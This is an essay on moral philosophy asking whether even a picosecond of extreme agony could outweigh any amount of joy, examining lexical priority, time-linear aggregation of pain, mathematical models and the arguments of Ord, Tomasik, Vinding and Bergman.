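# Can a picosecond of agony outweigh any amount of joy? Lexical priority for extreme suffering and adding up pain over time

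## What it means for suffering to outrank joy

Comparing lives, or whole worlds, requires weighing their suffering against their joy. Many philosophers hold that enough joy can make up for any suffering. Others hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of joy can make up for it, a position known as lexical priority for extreme suffering. This old disagreement becomes stranger when the suffering is extreme but lasts almost no time.

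Suppose someone can bring about one of two worlds. One is empty, with nobody to feel anything. In the other, ten billion people live for a thousand years each in steady delight, except that one of them spends a single picosecond, a trillionth of a second, in agony. Here "agony" and "extreme suffering" both mean suffering at or above whatever intensity a given view singles out, such as the point where the sufferer finds it unbearable. "Joy" means any positive experience, from mild pleasure to bliss.

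On the outweighing view, enough joy can outweigh any finite suffering, so the populated world is far better. On the any-duration view, no amount of joy can outweigh extreme suffering, however brief, so the empty world is better. On the minimum-duration view, agony takes priority over joy only if it lasts long enough. A picosecond is presumably far too short, so the populated world is again better.

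The choice resembles one that the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed in 2010, which Knutsson and Vinding discuss in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics. Hurka compares an empty world with one that contains billions of ecstatically happy people and one brief toothache, and he finds it absurd to prefer the empty world. A defender of the any-duration view can agree, because an ordinary toothache is not agony. The picosecond is harder for the same person to dismiss, because on this view suffering has priority because of its intensity, and the picosecond of pain has the full intensity of agony.

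"Better" here only ranks outcomes. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a person can think one outcome better than another and still think it wrong to destroy anything to bring it about.

### Adding up pain

A good outweighs a bad when having both is at least as good as having neither. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of people who sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). If the sprint causes 5 units of discomfort and the play brings 30 units of pleasure, the play outweighs the sprint by 25 units. A play that brought exactly 5 units of pleasure would still outweigh the sprint, but one that brought only 3 would not.

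Aggregation combines separate amounts of good or bad, spread over moments or over people, into a total. The rule that matters most for the picosecond is time-linear aggregation, under which the badness of a constant pain is proportional to how long it lasts. If ten minutes of a steady toothache are 10 units bad, five minutes are 5 units bad and twenty minutes are 20. The rule covers one pain at one intensity, so by itself it doesn't determine how a toothache compares with a burn.

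A more ambitious formula does compare them, by multiplying intensity by duration. A pain of intensity 6 that lasts ten seconds then has a badness of 60, and so does a pain of intensity 3 that lasts twenty seconds. Real pains rise and fall, and for these the formula becomes an area. Draw a graph with time along the bottom and intensity up the side; the badness of the episode is the area under the curve, or in the notation of calculus

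B = ∫ i(t) dt,

where i(t) is the intensity at time t. A pain that climbs evenly from 0 to 8 over ten seconds and fades evenly back to 0 over the next ten traces a triangle, with an area of ½ × 20 × 8 = 80. A constant pain of intensity 4 over the same twenty seconds traces a rectangle of the same area, and so counts as equally bad. On such a graph a picosecond of agony is a strip as tall as any other stretch of agony and almost without width.

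Intensity here refers to the experience, not its cause. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, notes that touching an object at 200 degrees for a split second may cause no suffering, while a long burn at 100 degrees can be dreadful. The multiplication requires a scale on which 6 is twice 3, but most pain ratings only put pains in order. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, observes that a pain rated 100 on such an ordinal scale is not made up of a hundred mild pains. Whether it is as bad as a hundred mild pains added together is a separate question. Time-linear aggregation avoids this problem because it requires numbers only for duration.

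A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, which is about the same fraction that a second is of 31,700 years, a period several times longer than recorded history. If a second of agony is 100 units bad, time-linear aggregation makes a picosecond of it 0.0000000001 units bad.

### Lexical priority and very large weights

One thing has lexical priority over another when some amount of the first matters more than any amount of the second. The name comes from the lexicon, or dictionary, in which every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow. Worlds can be ranked the same way using two numbers, the amount of agony and then the balance of everything else. The world with less agony is better, and the second number matters only when the first numbers tie. The empty world, (0, 0), is therefore better than a world with one unit of agony and a trillion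 units of joy, (1, 1,000,000,000,000).

Lexical priority differs from giving agony a very heavy weight. Suppose someone thinks that only a billion years of happy life could outweigh a second of agony. With time-linear aggregation, a picosecond of that agony would be outweighed by a trillionth of a billion years of happy life, which is a little under nine hours. If the weight were a billion times heavier, the picosecond would require a million happy years, and the ten trillion years of delight in the populated world would supply that many times over. Scales of this kind are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of any smaller amount exceed any larger amount. Lexical priority is not Archimedean, because no number of happy years is enough to outweigh the agony.

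Ord also objects to heavy finite weights because suffering and happiness have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear what "suffering counts ten times as much" could mean. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, so suffering can't have extra weight. If the unit is contribution to a person's well-being, suffering can have extra weight, but this implies that some trades that leave people better off are wrong, such as accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. Lexical priority avoids the problem with units because no amount of joy outweighs agony, whatever finite factor the scale of joy is multiplied by. But, as Ord says, the problem with trades returns wherever the suffering is above the threshold.

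Brian Tomasik distinguishes two claims in his essay *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* The first is that extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness. The second is that the two are incomparable in strength, but preventing suffering has dominant moral priority. Tomasik defends the second claim. Someone who accepts it can give agony lexical priority without asserting that it is a bigger quantity of anything.

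Because the definition requires only "some amount", a person can believe that a full day of the worst torture outranks all possible joy without yet having an opinion about a second of it. The any-duration view is the stronger claim that every amount of agony, however brief, outranks all possible joy. Time-linear aggregation gives a reason to extend the claim from a day to a picosecond, because it leaves no length of time at which the badness of agony changes in kind.

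### Priority over joy and priority over milder pain

The claim that agony outranks joy is separate from the claim that it outranks lesser suffering such as headaches, though writers on the subject often switch between them without saying so. Someone could think that no number of headaches is as bad as an hour of torture, but that a sublime enough happiness could outweigh the torture.

It is harder to give agony priority over joy without also giving it priority over headaches. Suppose that a billion headaches are at least as bad as an hour of agony, and that some large amount of joy outweighs the billion headaches. The joy and the headaches together are then at least as good as nothing. If replacing one part of a world with something no worse never makes the whole worse, we can swap the headaches for the agony and the result is still at least as good as nothing, so the joy outweighs the agony.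 Anyone who accepts this principle but denies that joy can outweigh the agony must say either that no number of headaches is as bad as the agony or that joy cannot outweigh the headaches either. Most people who give agony priority over joy will prefer the first option, and so will also give it priority over headaches.

This limits how they can use intensity multiplied by duration. With duration measured in seconds, a day of agony at intensity 100 comes to 8,640,000 units, and a pain of intensity 1 passes that total after a hundred days. Vinding points out more generally that if real numbers represent the badness of every pain, and the numbers simply add, it follows trivially that enough mild discomfort is worse than any extreme suffering. Those assumptions therefore already rule out lexical priority.

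A defender of lexical priority can still measure areas, but has to keep two separate totals, one for agony and one for everything else. Suppose the lexical threshold, the intensity at which suffering gains priority, is 9. If a pain stays at 5 for an hour except for two seconds at 9.5, those two seconds count toward the agony total and the rest of the hour counts toward the ordinary one. Within each total, pain that lasts twice as long is twice as bad. No amount in the ordinary total adds anything to the agony total.

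### Three views that people run together

Much of this debate is about negative utilitarianism, a family of theories on which the right act is the one with the best outcome, and suffering counts for more than happiness when ranking outcomes. Ord rejects all of these theories and classifies them by how much more suffering counts than happiness.

Absolute negative utilitarianism is Ord's name for the view that only suffering counts. Ord imagines a painless utopia that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. Nobody would suffer from the loss, so an absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent it.

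Lexical negative utilitarianism gives happiness some value, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. Its adherents would save the utopia, since happiness decides between outcomes with equal suffering. But if one of the inhabitants pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, adherents must prefer muzak and potatoes for everyone if that would prevent the prick, even though the inhabitant thinks the scent of the rose makes up for it.

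Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism drops the claim about thorns but holds that there is "some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh", in Ord's words. Enough happiness can outweigh anything less. In Ord's remaining type, weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counts for more than happiness at some finite rate, like the billion years for a second, so enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering.

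A picosecond of agony is a problem for the threshold view in particular. People who think that only suffering counts, or that any suffering outranks any joy, already accept that a pinprick can make an otherwise perfect world worse than no world at all, so the picosecond adds no new difficulty for them. Much of the threshold view's appeal is that it is supposed to deny trivial harms this power. A picosecond of agony seems trivial in duration but as serious as possible in intensity.

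Ord's definition does not specify whether an "amount" of suffering is an intensity, a length of time at that intensity, or a number of victims. A threshold set by intensity alone gives the any-duration view, while one that also depends on duration gives a minimum-duration view. Vinding describes one way to reach the latter, in which a constant pain may be endurable at first and gain priority only once it becomes unbearable. It can also matter whose joy is weighed against the suffering. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, separates thresholds within one life from thresholds between people, and doubts that a single within-life threshold could fit everyone, since some survivors of atrocity find new meaning in life and others never recover. In the populated world, the victim of the picosecond also has a thousand years of delight, so the case tests both kinds of threshold.

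None of this requires utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* objects that Ord opens by stressing how few philosophers support negative utilitarianism, although his stated target is only the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, which many philosophers accept without being utilitarians. The objection is fair, so the puzzle applies to anyone who ranks outcomes with a threshold, whatever else they believe about rights or duties.

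### Gurney and Sidgwick

The Center for Reducing Suffering traces the threshold view to the English writer Edmund Gurney (1847–88), well before its modern defenders. Gurney gave up medicine after four years because the suffering in a teaching hospital became unbearable to watch, and later discussed the ethics of pain in relation to animal experiments in *Tertium Quid* (1887). According to Derek Greatrex's summary in *Edmund Gurney*, Gurney argued that no amount of moderate suffering in many creatures can equal intolerable pain in one, and so accepted experiments that cause slight, brief distress for a great benefit but not those that cause severe pain. Henry Sidgwick had reason to resist this view. As Skelton (2019) explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, Sidgwick held that the right act was the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. Calculating a surplus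 requires a common scale. Sidgwick took Gurney to mean that torture can be "incommensurable with moderate pain", and replied that this matched neither Sidgwick's own experience nor common sense, since even people known for their caution do not act as if they should bear any amount of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. That observation is hard to dispute, but it is weaker evidence than Sidgwick needed. People neglect small risks of all sorts, so someone who ignores a remote chance of torture may never have judged that enough moderate pain would be worse.

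## How the picosecond argument works

Gurney and Sidgwick disagreed about whether enough moderate pain could be as bad as torture. Modern critics of lexical views often make the same comparison. For example, the "sequencing objection" in *Against negative utilitarianism* compares torture that no joy could outweigh with a mild headache, which some joy presumably could outweigh. In the picosecond argument, all the suffering has the same intensity and only its length changes, so the argument doesn't depend on comparing agony with milder pain. It has three premises.

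1. No amount of joy outweighs one second of agony.
2. One second of agony is no worse than 10¹² separate picoseconds of it (10¹² is a trillion).
3. Amounts of joy can be added together, so a trillion helpings of some joy are also an amount of joy.

Now suppose that some joy, J, outweighs a picosecond of agony, so that the two together are at least as good as nothing. Adding this package to an empty world doesn't make it worse, by the principle used earlier to compare agony with headaches: replacing one part of a world with something no worse never makes the whole worse. Adding a trillion such packages, one at a time, gives a world with a trillion separate picoseconds of agony and 10¹² × J of joy, which is still no worse than the empty world. One unbroken second of agony is no worse than the trillion picoseconds, so it can replace them without making the world worse. Then 10¹² × J outweighs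 a second of agony. This contradicts the assumption that no amount of joy can do that, so no joy outweighs the picosecond either.

The argument doesn't depend on the number a trillion. The same steps work if the agony lasts a thousandth of a second or far less than a picosecond, so the conclusion covers agony of any length.

### The argument in numbers

If an hour of joy outweighed a picosecond of agony, a trillion hours of joy, or about 114 million years, would outweigh a second of agony. Imagine a woman who lives happily for 114 million years, except that she feels a picosecond of agony every hour, which adds up to one second. Anyone who thinks an hour of joy makes up for a picosecond of agony should think this life at least as good as no life. Now imagine that she is just as happy, but all the agony comes in a single second at the start. Anyone who thinks no joy can outweigh a second of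 agony must think this life worse than no life. A person who holds both opinions has to believe that having the agony all at once makes the life worse than no life.

The argument is easier to defend because it adds up pain only within one woman's life. The article *Separateness of persons* notes wide agreement that self-interest requires adding up harms and benefits across the moments of one's own life, as when someone puts up with the dentist now to avoid worse later. Adding them up across different people is more controversial. But the dentist example shows only that people can trade one moment against another, not that a minute of drilling is no worse than sixty separate seconds of it.

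With time-linear aggregation, the price of a picosecond in joy fixes the price of a second, and the other way round:

| Joy needed to outweigh a picosecond of agony | Joy needed to outweigh a second of agony |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 31,700 years |
| 32 seconds | 1 million years |
| 1 hour | 114 million years |
| 1 day | 2.7 billion years |

Supporters of the outweighing view can read the table from right to left. Doing so also requires the reverse of the second premise, that a trillion separate picoseconds are no worse than the unbroken second. Time-linear aggregation implies both the second premise and its reverse.

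Some people have put figures on such trades. In a forum discussion, *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) described severe pain as more important than pleasure by a very large but finite amount. Peter Hurford recalled that Tomasik would accept two minutes of burning at the stake only for at least a million extra years as good as the best year of his life. Tomasik replied that the figure varied from day to day, sometimes above a million years, sometimes nearer a thousand, and perhaps as low as a hundred. At a million years, about a quarter of a second of joy would make up for a picosecond of burning, and at a hundred years, about 26 millionths of a second would. Hurford's own figure was 20,000 to 200,000 times lower than a million years, which means five to fifty years of joy for the two minutes and at most 13 millionths of a second for the picosecond.

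These views differ enormously on how much joy would outweigh burning at the stake, but on all of them a picosecond of it is trivial. The picosecond is a serious matter only for someone who thinks no finite amount of joy is enough, since a trillionth of an infinite amount is still infinite.

### How much linearity the argument requires

In *Welfare and felt duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen treats it as obvious that a pain is worse the longer it lasts. The picosecond argument requires a stronger premise that also limits how much worse the longer pain can be, though it doesn't require strict time-linear aggregation.

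Suppose the badness of an unbroken agony grows with the square root of its length, so that agony has to last four times as long to be twice as bad. A second of agony is then only a million times as bad as a picosecond, and a trillion separate picoseconds are far worse than one unbroken second, so the second premise holds. It also holds if duration doesn't matter at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes the philosopher Joseph Mendola's principle that we should improve "the condition of the worst-off moment of phenomenal experience in the world". If only the worst moment matters, a second of agony is no worse than a single picosecond at the same intensity, and so no worse than a trillion of them.

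The argument can fail only if a full second of agony is worse than a trillion separate picoseconds of it. Suppose badness grows with the square of length, so that agony twice as long is four times as bad. A full second is then 10²⁴ times as bad as a picosecond, and the second premise is false, because a trillion separate picoseconds are together only a trillionth as bad as the full second. But anyone who thinks an hour of joy outweighs a picosecond of agony must still accept that some amount of joy outweighs the full second. Since 10²⁴ separate picoseconds are as bad as the full second, 10²⁴ hours of joy, about 114 million trillion years, would outweigh it. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to hold that the full second is worse than *any* number of separate picoseconds.

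This means there must be a jump somewhere between a second and a picosecond. Halving a second forty times leaves slightly less than a picosecond. Suppose that, at every halving, some finite number of the shorter agonies were at least as bad as one of the longer. Multiplying the forty numbers would then give a finite number of picoseconds of agony at least as bad as the second. Anyone who denies that such a number exists must therefore accept that, for at least one halving, the longer agony is worse than any number of agonies half as long. Views on which agony must last a while accept such a jump.

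The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a related argument with smaller steps in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Replacing a ten-minute pain with 100,000 equally intense pains that each last nine minutes and 59 seconds seems to make things worse. Replacing each of those with another 100,000 pains, each a second shorter again, seems worse still. After 599 rounds of replacement, there are 10²⁹⁹⁵ pains that each last one second. If every round makes things worse, these one-second pains are together worse than the original ten-minute pain.

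The steps are hard to reject while the pains are still long. If the badness of pain is proportional to its duration, less than one percent more pains would make up for each cut in length, and Bentham's Bulldog allows 100,000 times as many. Bentham's Bulldog describes the cuts as imperceptible, but the last one halves the pain, from two seconds to one, so it is easier to reject. Someone who thinks brief pain is different in kind could reject that step, or draw the line somewhere between a second and a picosecond, without denying anything about the longer pains.

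### Two models of the conclusion

Two mathematical models show that a picosecond of agony can, without contradiction, be both a trillionth as bad as a second of agony and too bad for any amount of joy to outweigh.

One of them extends the earlier dictionary ranking, which compares agony first. Each world is a pair (a, r), where a is its agony in seconds and r is the balance of everything else. The sum of two worlds is (a₁ + a₂, r₁ + r₂). A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so a picosecond of agony with joy J is (10⁻¹², J), and a trillion of these add up to (1, 10¹² × J). Both pairs rank below the empty world, (0, 0), however large J is. All three premises are true in this model, and so is the principle about replacing parts.

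Amounts in the agony column still add up normally. Two picoseconds are (2 × 10⁻¹², 0), twice as much agony as one. Elif, a commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, reasons this way about five levels of pain. Elif would prevent a second at the highest level rather than 10¹⁰⁰ years at the level below. When both pains are at the highest level, however, Elif multiplies intensity by duration, and would prevent 10¹⁰⁰ years of very slightly milder pain rather than a second of the worst.

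The dictionary ranking can describe either an any-duration view or a minimum-duration view, depending on which column a picosecond of agony goes in. Suppose the agony column counts only unbroken agonies that last at least a second, and shorter ones go into r with the headaches. Worlds still add up and the ranking still works like a dictionary, but now enough joy outweighs a picosecond of agony, and a full second of agony is worse than any number of agonies that each last a picosecond.

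The other model gives each world a single hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary real numbers with infinite numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any nonzero ordinary number. A second of agony has the value −ω, where ω is one of the infinite numbers, and every finite amount of joy has an ordinary positive value. No such amount of joy outweighs the agony, because −ω plus any ordinary number is still negative.

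A picosecond of agony has the value −ω/10¹², which is also infinite. If ω/10¹² were smaller than an ordinary number N, ω would be smaller than 10¹² × N. But 10¹² × N is also an ordinary number, and ω is larger than every ordinary number. Two picoseconds have the value −2ω/10¹², which is twice as bad as one. Joy still makes a difference, since −ω + 5 is better than −ω + 3.

The usual arithmetic with ∞ would not work here, because dividing ∞ by a trillion or adding 5 to it still gives ∞. A picosecond of agony would then be exactly as bad as a century of it, and joy would make no difference once there was any agony. With the hyperreals or the pairs, someone can call agony "infinitely bad" without accepting these consequences.

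The two models give different results for infinite joy. A bliss with the value ω would outweigh a second of agony in the hyperreal model, but not in the pair model, because there all joy goes into the second column. The hyperreal model therefore fits lexical priority only if every joy has a finite value.

### Four ways to respond

There are four ways to respond to the argument: accept the conclusion, deny lexicality, deny that the parts add up, or deny that agony can be so brief.

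Vinding (2020) comes close to accepting the conclusion in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, arguing that even a split second of suffering that the sufferer finds unendurable is worse than endurable suffering of any length, because the sufferer's own evaluation should decide. Vinding also holds that no good can outweigh unendurable suffering, so the claim applies to joy as well. Aaron Bergman, who defends a lexical view, discussed the question in 2025 as the "time-granularity problem", asking whether a second of extreme suffering is enough for priority, or a nanosecond, or something far shorter. He began writing intending to say that any duration is enough, but ended up unsure.

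Denying lexicality means giving up the premise that no amount of joy outweighs a second of agony. For every length of agony, some finite amount of joy is then enough to offset it, but the amount needed grows without limit as the agony gets longer. If each picosecond of agony takes an hour of joy to offset, a day of agony takes about ten trillion years of joy. The populated world in the opening example contains that much, so it would still be roughly as good as an empty world if its one picosecond of agony were replaced with a day.

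Several views allow that joy could outweigh each picosecond of agony alone but not all of them together. On a minimum-duration view, an unbroken second is worse than any number of separate picoseconds. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to Bergman, discusses another view, on which joy can outweigh suffering until the world's total suffering reaches some level, whether through one terrible episode or many lesser ones. Joy can then outweigh a single picosecond of agony in an otherwise painless world, but a trillion of them may reach that level. This blocks the step that adds one acceptable package after another to the empty world.

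The essay objects that, on such a view, whether ice cream makes up for a poke with a paperclip could depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago or three galaxies away. The view also does little to solve the picosecond problem. If the threshold is no higher than one terrible episode, past suffering has already crossed it, so no joy outweighs any further suffering, including a picosecond of agony.

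The value of joy can also fail to add up, if it has a ceiling. Suppose a second of agony is 100 units bad, the first million years of happiness are worth 25 units, and each further million is worth half as much as the one before. All the joy in a world is then worth less than 50 units, which can't outweigh the second of agony, though a little joy easily outweighs a picosecond of it. But 100,000 headaches at a thousandth of a unit each would also be too bad for any joy to outweigh, and threshold views were supposed to treat headaches differently from agony. And once a world has had forty million years of happiness, all further joy is worth less than 0.00000000005 units, too little to outweigh one more picosecond of agony. Bentham's Bulldog objects to a similar pattern of shrinking values for mild pains, because it is hard to see why one person's pain should matter less when strangers in distant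 galaxies are also in pain, and this objection is at least as good when applied to joy.

Finally, someone can deny that a picosecond of agony is possible. As Vinding noted, a split-second burn may cause no suffering. Elif suggests that an extreme stimulus lasting a ten-thousandth of a second may produce no feeling, and Bergman doubts that a nanosecond with a hand on a hot frying pan feels like a nanosecond in the middle of an hour there. If so, the premise about separate picoseconds concerns things that never happen. The argument still applies to the shortest agony that can happen. If that lasts a twentieth of a second, any joy that outweighed it would, multiplied by twenty, outweigh a full second, so no joy outweighs a twentieth of a second of agony. People who favour lexical priority may find this conclusion much easier to accept than the one about picoseconds.

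Even if no agony could last only a picosecond, a picosecond can be the last part of an agony long enough to feel. In the pair model, a day of torture is (86,400, 0). Stopping it a picosecond early lowers the first number by a trillionth, and that reduction outranks any amount of joy.

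## The case for giving extreme suffering lexical priority

The picosecond argument troubles only people who already believe that some amount of agony outweighs any amount of joy. They believe this for different reasons. Some trust the judgement of people in agony, others ask what a perfectly informed person would choose, and others start from general principles about comparing populations. The reason matters because an argument that justifies lexical priority for seventy years of torture may not justify it for one second.

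### Consent in the middle of agony

Brian Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering opens with necklacing, a method of killing used in 1980s South Africa in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight. The victim could take twenty minutes to die. Tomasik feels strongly that no happiness can make up for this, and suggests a test for where such suffering begins. In the test, a person in pain has a "Stop" button and a "Continue" button, and continuing will later bring them something they value. Later happiness can outweigh the pain if the person would choose "Continue" at every moment of it, but not if they would press "Stop" at even one.

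This gives the lexical threshold a natural location, the intensity at which the sufferer stops consenting. It also respects most of the trades that people make for themselves, since Ord's theatregoers consent to their sprint throughout. But as it stands, the test would give even pinpricks priority over paradise, because someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no reason to consent to it. Tomasik therefore suggests asking whether the person in pain would consent if they were going to live through all the pleasures and pains in the world afterwards. The prospect of paradise would usually be enough to make someone accept a pinprick, but not burning to death.

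Vinding defends a similar principle with two conditions. Sufferers must find the suffering unbearable, in the sense that they can't consent to it however hard they try, and they must judge that no good could outweigh it, "even if only for a brief experience-moment". Refusal alone would be too weak a test, because a person who believed on principle that no pain is ever worth any pleasure would press "Stop" at a pinprick. The first condition excludes the pinprick, since that person could bear it by trying. Animals can't make these judgements, so Vinding includes their suffering if it is as intense as suffering that people find unbearable.

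Vinding defends letting the sufferer's judgement settle the matter by asking who could overrule it. The most likely candidates are people who say that their own happiness justifies somebody else's agony, and Vinding thinks siding with them would be deeply unsympathetic. Vinding also imagines two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride, the other would hate it, and both would be perfectly content to stay off. Vinding thinks common sense favours staying off, arguably even if many more children would love the ride, and that if so, it must favour preventing torture even more strongly. The example is weaker than it looks, because people who would keep the children off may be objecting to forcing a frightened child onto a ride, rather than judging that the world with the ride is worse. Some of them would also change their minds if thousands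 of children were waiting to ride.

A more direct objection is that judgements made in agony are unreliable. People with addictions make choices in the moment that don't reflect how good or bad the results will be for them, and pain may distort choices at least as much. Tomasik takes this objection seriously and grants that the changes in a tortured brain are presumably not infinitely greater than those in moderate suffering. A tortured person who would trade away all future happiness for relief may only show how completely pain can take over someone's attention.

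Elliot Olds proposed a way to distinguish wanting relief from rejecting the whole bargain. Suppose someone agrees to torture in return for a reward and then, during the torture, can either stop existing or return to their exact brain state from before they agreed. Returning would end the pain immediately, but they would then agree again. Someone who would rather return than stop existing therefore wants relief but doesn't reject the bargain. Tomasik expects that he would choose to stop existing, to avoid facing the torture again, but allows that others might choose differently.

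Vinding's most useful evidence against the charge that agony makes people's judgements unreliable is the case of Dax Cowart, a pilot who was 25 when a propane explosion in 1973 burned two thirds of his skin and much of his hands, eyes and ears. Doctors treated him by force for 14 months while he repeatedly asked to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy. Pain was no longer distorting his judgement, yet he still wished he had died rather than undergone the treatment, and held that no happiness could compensate for it. But he was judging more than a year of agony and forced treatment, and some survivors of terrible suffering judge their lives differently. Tomasik finds it impossible to recall how bad past suffering felt, which suggests that survivors who say it was worthwhile may be underrating it.

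A further difficulty is that a person in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong the bliss a little. If a momentary plea to end agony gives agony priority over joy, a momentary plea to prolong bliss would seem to give bliss priority over suffering. Tomasik accepts that this view is consistent, and rejects it only because siding with the sufferer fits Tomasik's own moral intuitions better. Vinding doubts that any bliss has this effect, and doubts even more that anyone would stand by such a judgment afterwards, whereas Cowart did stand by his judgment about his suffering. Vinding adds that suffering can be too intense to bear, while happiness can't be too intense in any comparable way.

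These are real differences between suffering and happiness as people know them, but they don't rule out a being whose bliss is as overpowering as our worst pain. For that case, Vinding needs the further principle that we should side with whoever is worst off. Someone who accepts this principle has a good reason to put the threshold at the point where consent fails, but the facts about consent give others little reason to accept it.

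Tomasik also has a thought experiment that doesn't rely on consent. Pressing a button in an empty room will create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss as intense as the torture. Tomasik finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and guesses that at least half of people would agree. Their refusal would show that they give suffering extra weight, but not that they give it lexical priority. Someone who counted torture as three times as important as equally intense bliss would also refuse, but would press the button if it created four blissful minds.

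### The egoist who lives every life

Aaron Bergman imagines an ideal egoist who considers the question before the suffering begins, when pain can't confuse them. The egoist makes no errors of reasoning, knows exactly what any experience would feel like, and cares only about their own pleasure and suffering. They will live through every life in whichever world comes about, so the world that is best for them is also the best world according to a utilitarian who adds up everyone's pleasure and suffering.

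In one thought experiment, an egoist is offered seventy years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of happiness, even bliss that lasts until the heat death of the universe. Bergman would refuse, and thinks the ideal egoist would too. Bergman also imagines having accepted the offer and still judging, after all the torture is over, that it wasn't worth it.

Bergman supports this by distinguishing two ways of accepting torture. Most moral theories sometimes allow suffering when it is the only way to prevent worse suffering. The outweighing view goes further and implies that adding a being who boils alive for a trillion years can improve the world, provided that enough happy beings are added too. Very few of Bergman's utilitarian friends embrace this conclusion, and many recoil from it and look for some reason why their theory doesn't imply it.

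Some people accept the egoist's deal. One reader told Bergman they would take it "in a heartbeat". Bergman regards this as the real point of disagreement and offers the thought experiment as evidence rather than proof.

A refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose someone turns down ten billion years of bliss, then 10¹⁰⁰ years, then a number of years too large to write out, and finds every refusal equally easy. People would answer this way if no amount of bliss were enough, but also if they couldn't grasp the difference between the numbers. Bergman thinks people who blame bias face a heavy burden of proof, since they must believe it survives in a case designed to remove it. But the design removes bias only from the egoist. The argument relies on a prediction of what the egoist would choose, and the person making that prediction has an ordinary imagination.

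The length of the torture also matters. Many people would probably refuse seventy years of it but accept a minute. The egoist's refusal therefore supports lexical priority for a lifetime of torture, but supports it for shorter periods only when combined with a premise about how suffering adds up over time. Bergman has since become less confident even about the lifetime case, because of the problem of small steps in intensity.

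### What sufferers report

People are usually comfortable when they discuss extreme suffering. Bergman argues that this biases them, since neither language nor memory preserves what such suffering is like, and that they should give serious weight to people who have experienced it. Bergman gives a mild example from a hiking trip without enough food. Bergman was very hungry for about five days, and made a deliberate effort to remember that the hunger was worse than a well-fed person can appreciate.

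The reports that Bergman quotes are much grimmer. A patient with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain around one eye, compares them to someone pushing a pencil into the eyeball and never letting up. Another person describes akathisia, a state of unbearable restlessness that some psychiatric drugs can cause, as like being "continually doused with gasoline and lit on fire". Bergman notes that both conditions have driven people to suicide. Vinding adds accounts from torture survivors. The journalist Jacobo Timerman, whom the Argentine military tortured in the 1970s, concluded that it was impossible to convey such pain to anyone else.

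These accounts make it hard to trust a comfortable person's low estimate of how much good would outweigh agony. It is less clear that they show no amount would be enough. The cluster headache patient had thought of jumping from the top of a building, but knew that the attacks would end and then stay away for three to five years. A supporter of the outweighing view could take this as a judgement that the good years are worth the attacks. Bergman warns against that reading, because people who did kill themselves can't give interviews. This is a reason not to treat survivors as evidence for the outweighing view, but it doesn't make the suicides evidence for lexical priority either. A person can want to die because the future looks painful, without thinking that no future could be good enough.

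Sufferers' testimony is also limited because they have probably never felt a joy as intense as their pain. Tomasik repeats an evolutionary explanation from Carl Shulman. A single event, such as being eaten, can end an animal's chances to reproduce, but even the best event improves them only modestly, so natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. If this is right, a patient's claim that no happiness would be worth the pain is good evidence about human happiness but much weaker evidence about happiness beyond anything humans feel. Bergman accepts that the explanation has some force, but replies that evolution can give people true beliefs by accident, and that a patient's judgement about a headache needn't depend on how good pleasure can get.

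### Whether utilitarianism rules out lexical priority

Bergman makes a separate, logical claim that doesn't depend on torture cases or testimony. Many people assume that total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their sum of well-being, already implies that enough joy can outweigh any suffering. According to Bergman it doesn't. The theory has five parts:

1. The rightness of an act depends only on its consequences.
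2. Only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves.
3. Everyone's pleasure and suffering count equally.
4. The value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it.
5. The best world is the one with the greatest sum.

None of the theory's five parts specifies what kind of quantity is being added up. To conclude that joy can always win, a utilitarian must also assume that all well-being sits on a single scale of real numbers, or something very like one. Suppose that a week of torture is worth −2 billion and a nice day at the beach is worth 15. Then 133,333,334 days at the beach outweigh the week of torture, and some number of days would be enough whatever the two figures were. This is the Archimedean property again, and it comes from the real-number scale. The dictionary ranking also fits all five parts, since it adds up well-being and treats everyone alike, but it gives agony lexical priority.

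Defenders of a single scale sometimes cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a real number so that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected value. One of the conditions is continuity. Take a blissful world, a dull world that is worse, and a world of agony that is worse still. Continuity requires that some gamble between the blissful world and the world of agony be exactly as good as the dull world for certain. Anyone who gives agony lexical priority will deny this, because on their view any chance of agony, however small, makes the gamble worse than the dull world. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them. Rejecting continuity doesn't make them incoherent, since they can still rank every option, and nobody can lead them through a series of trades that leaves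 them worse off by their own standards.

Bergman is right about the logic, but it shows only that lexical priority is compatible with the five parts. One reader objected that "utilitarian" is a useful word because it identifies people who think any bad can be outweighed, but this objection concerns only the name of Bergman's view.

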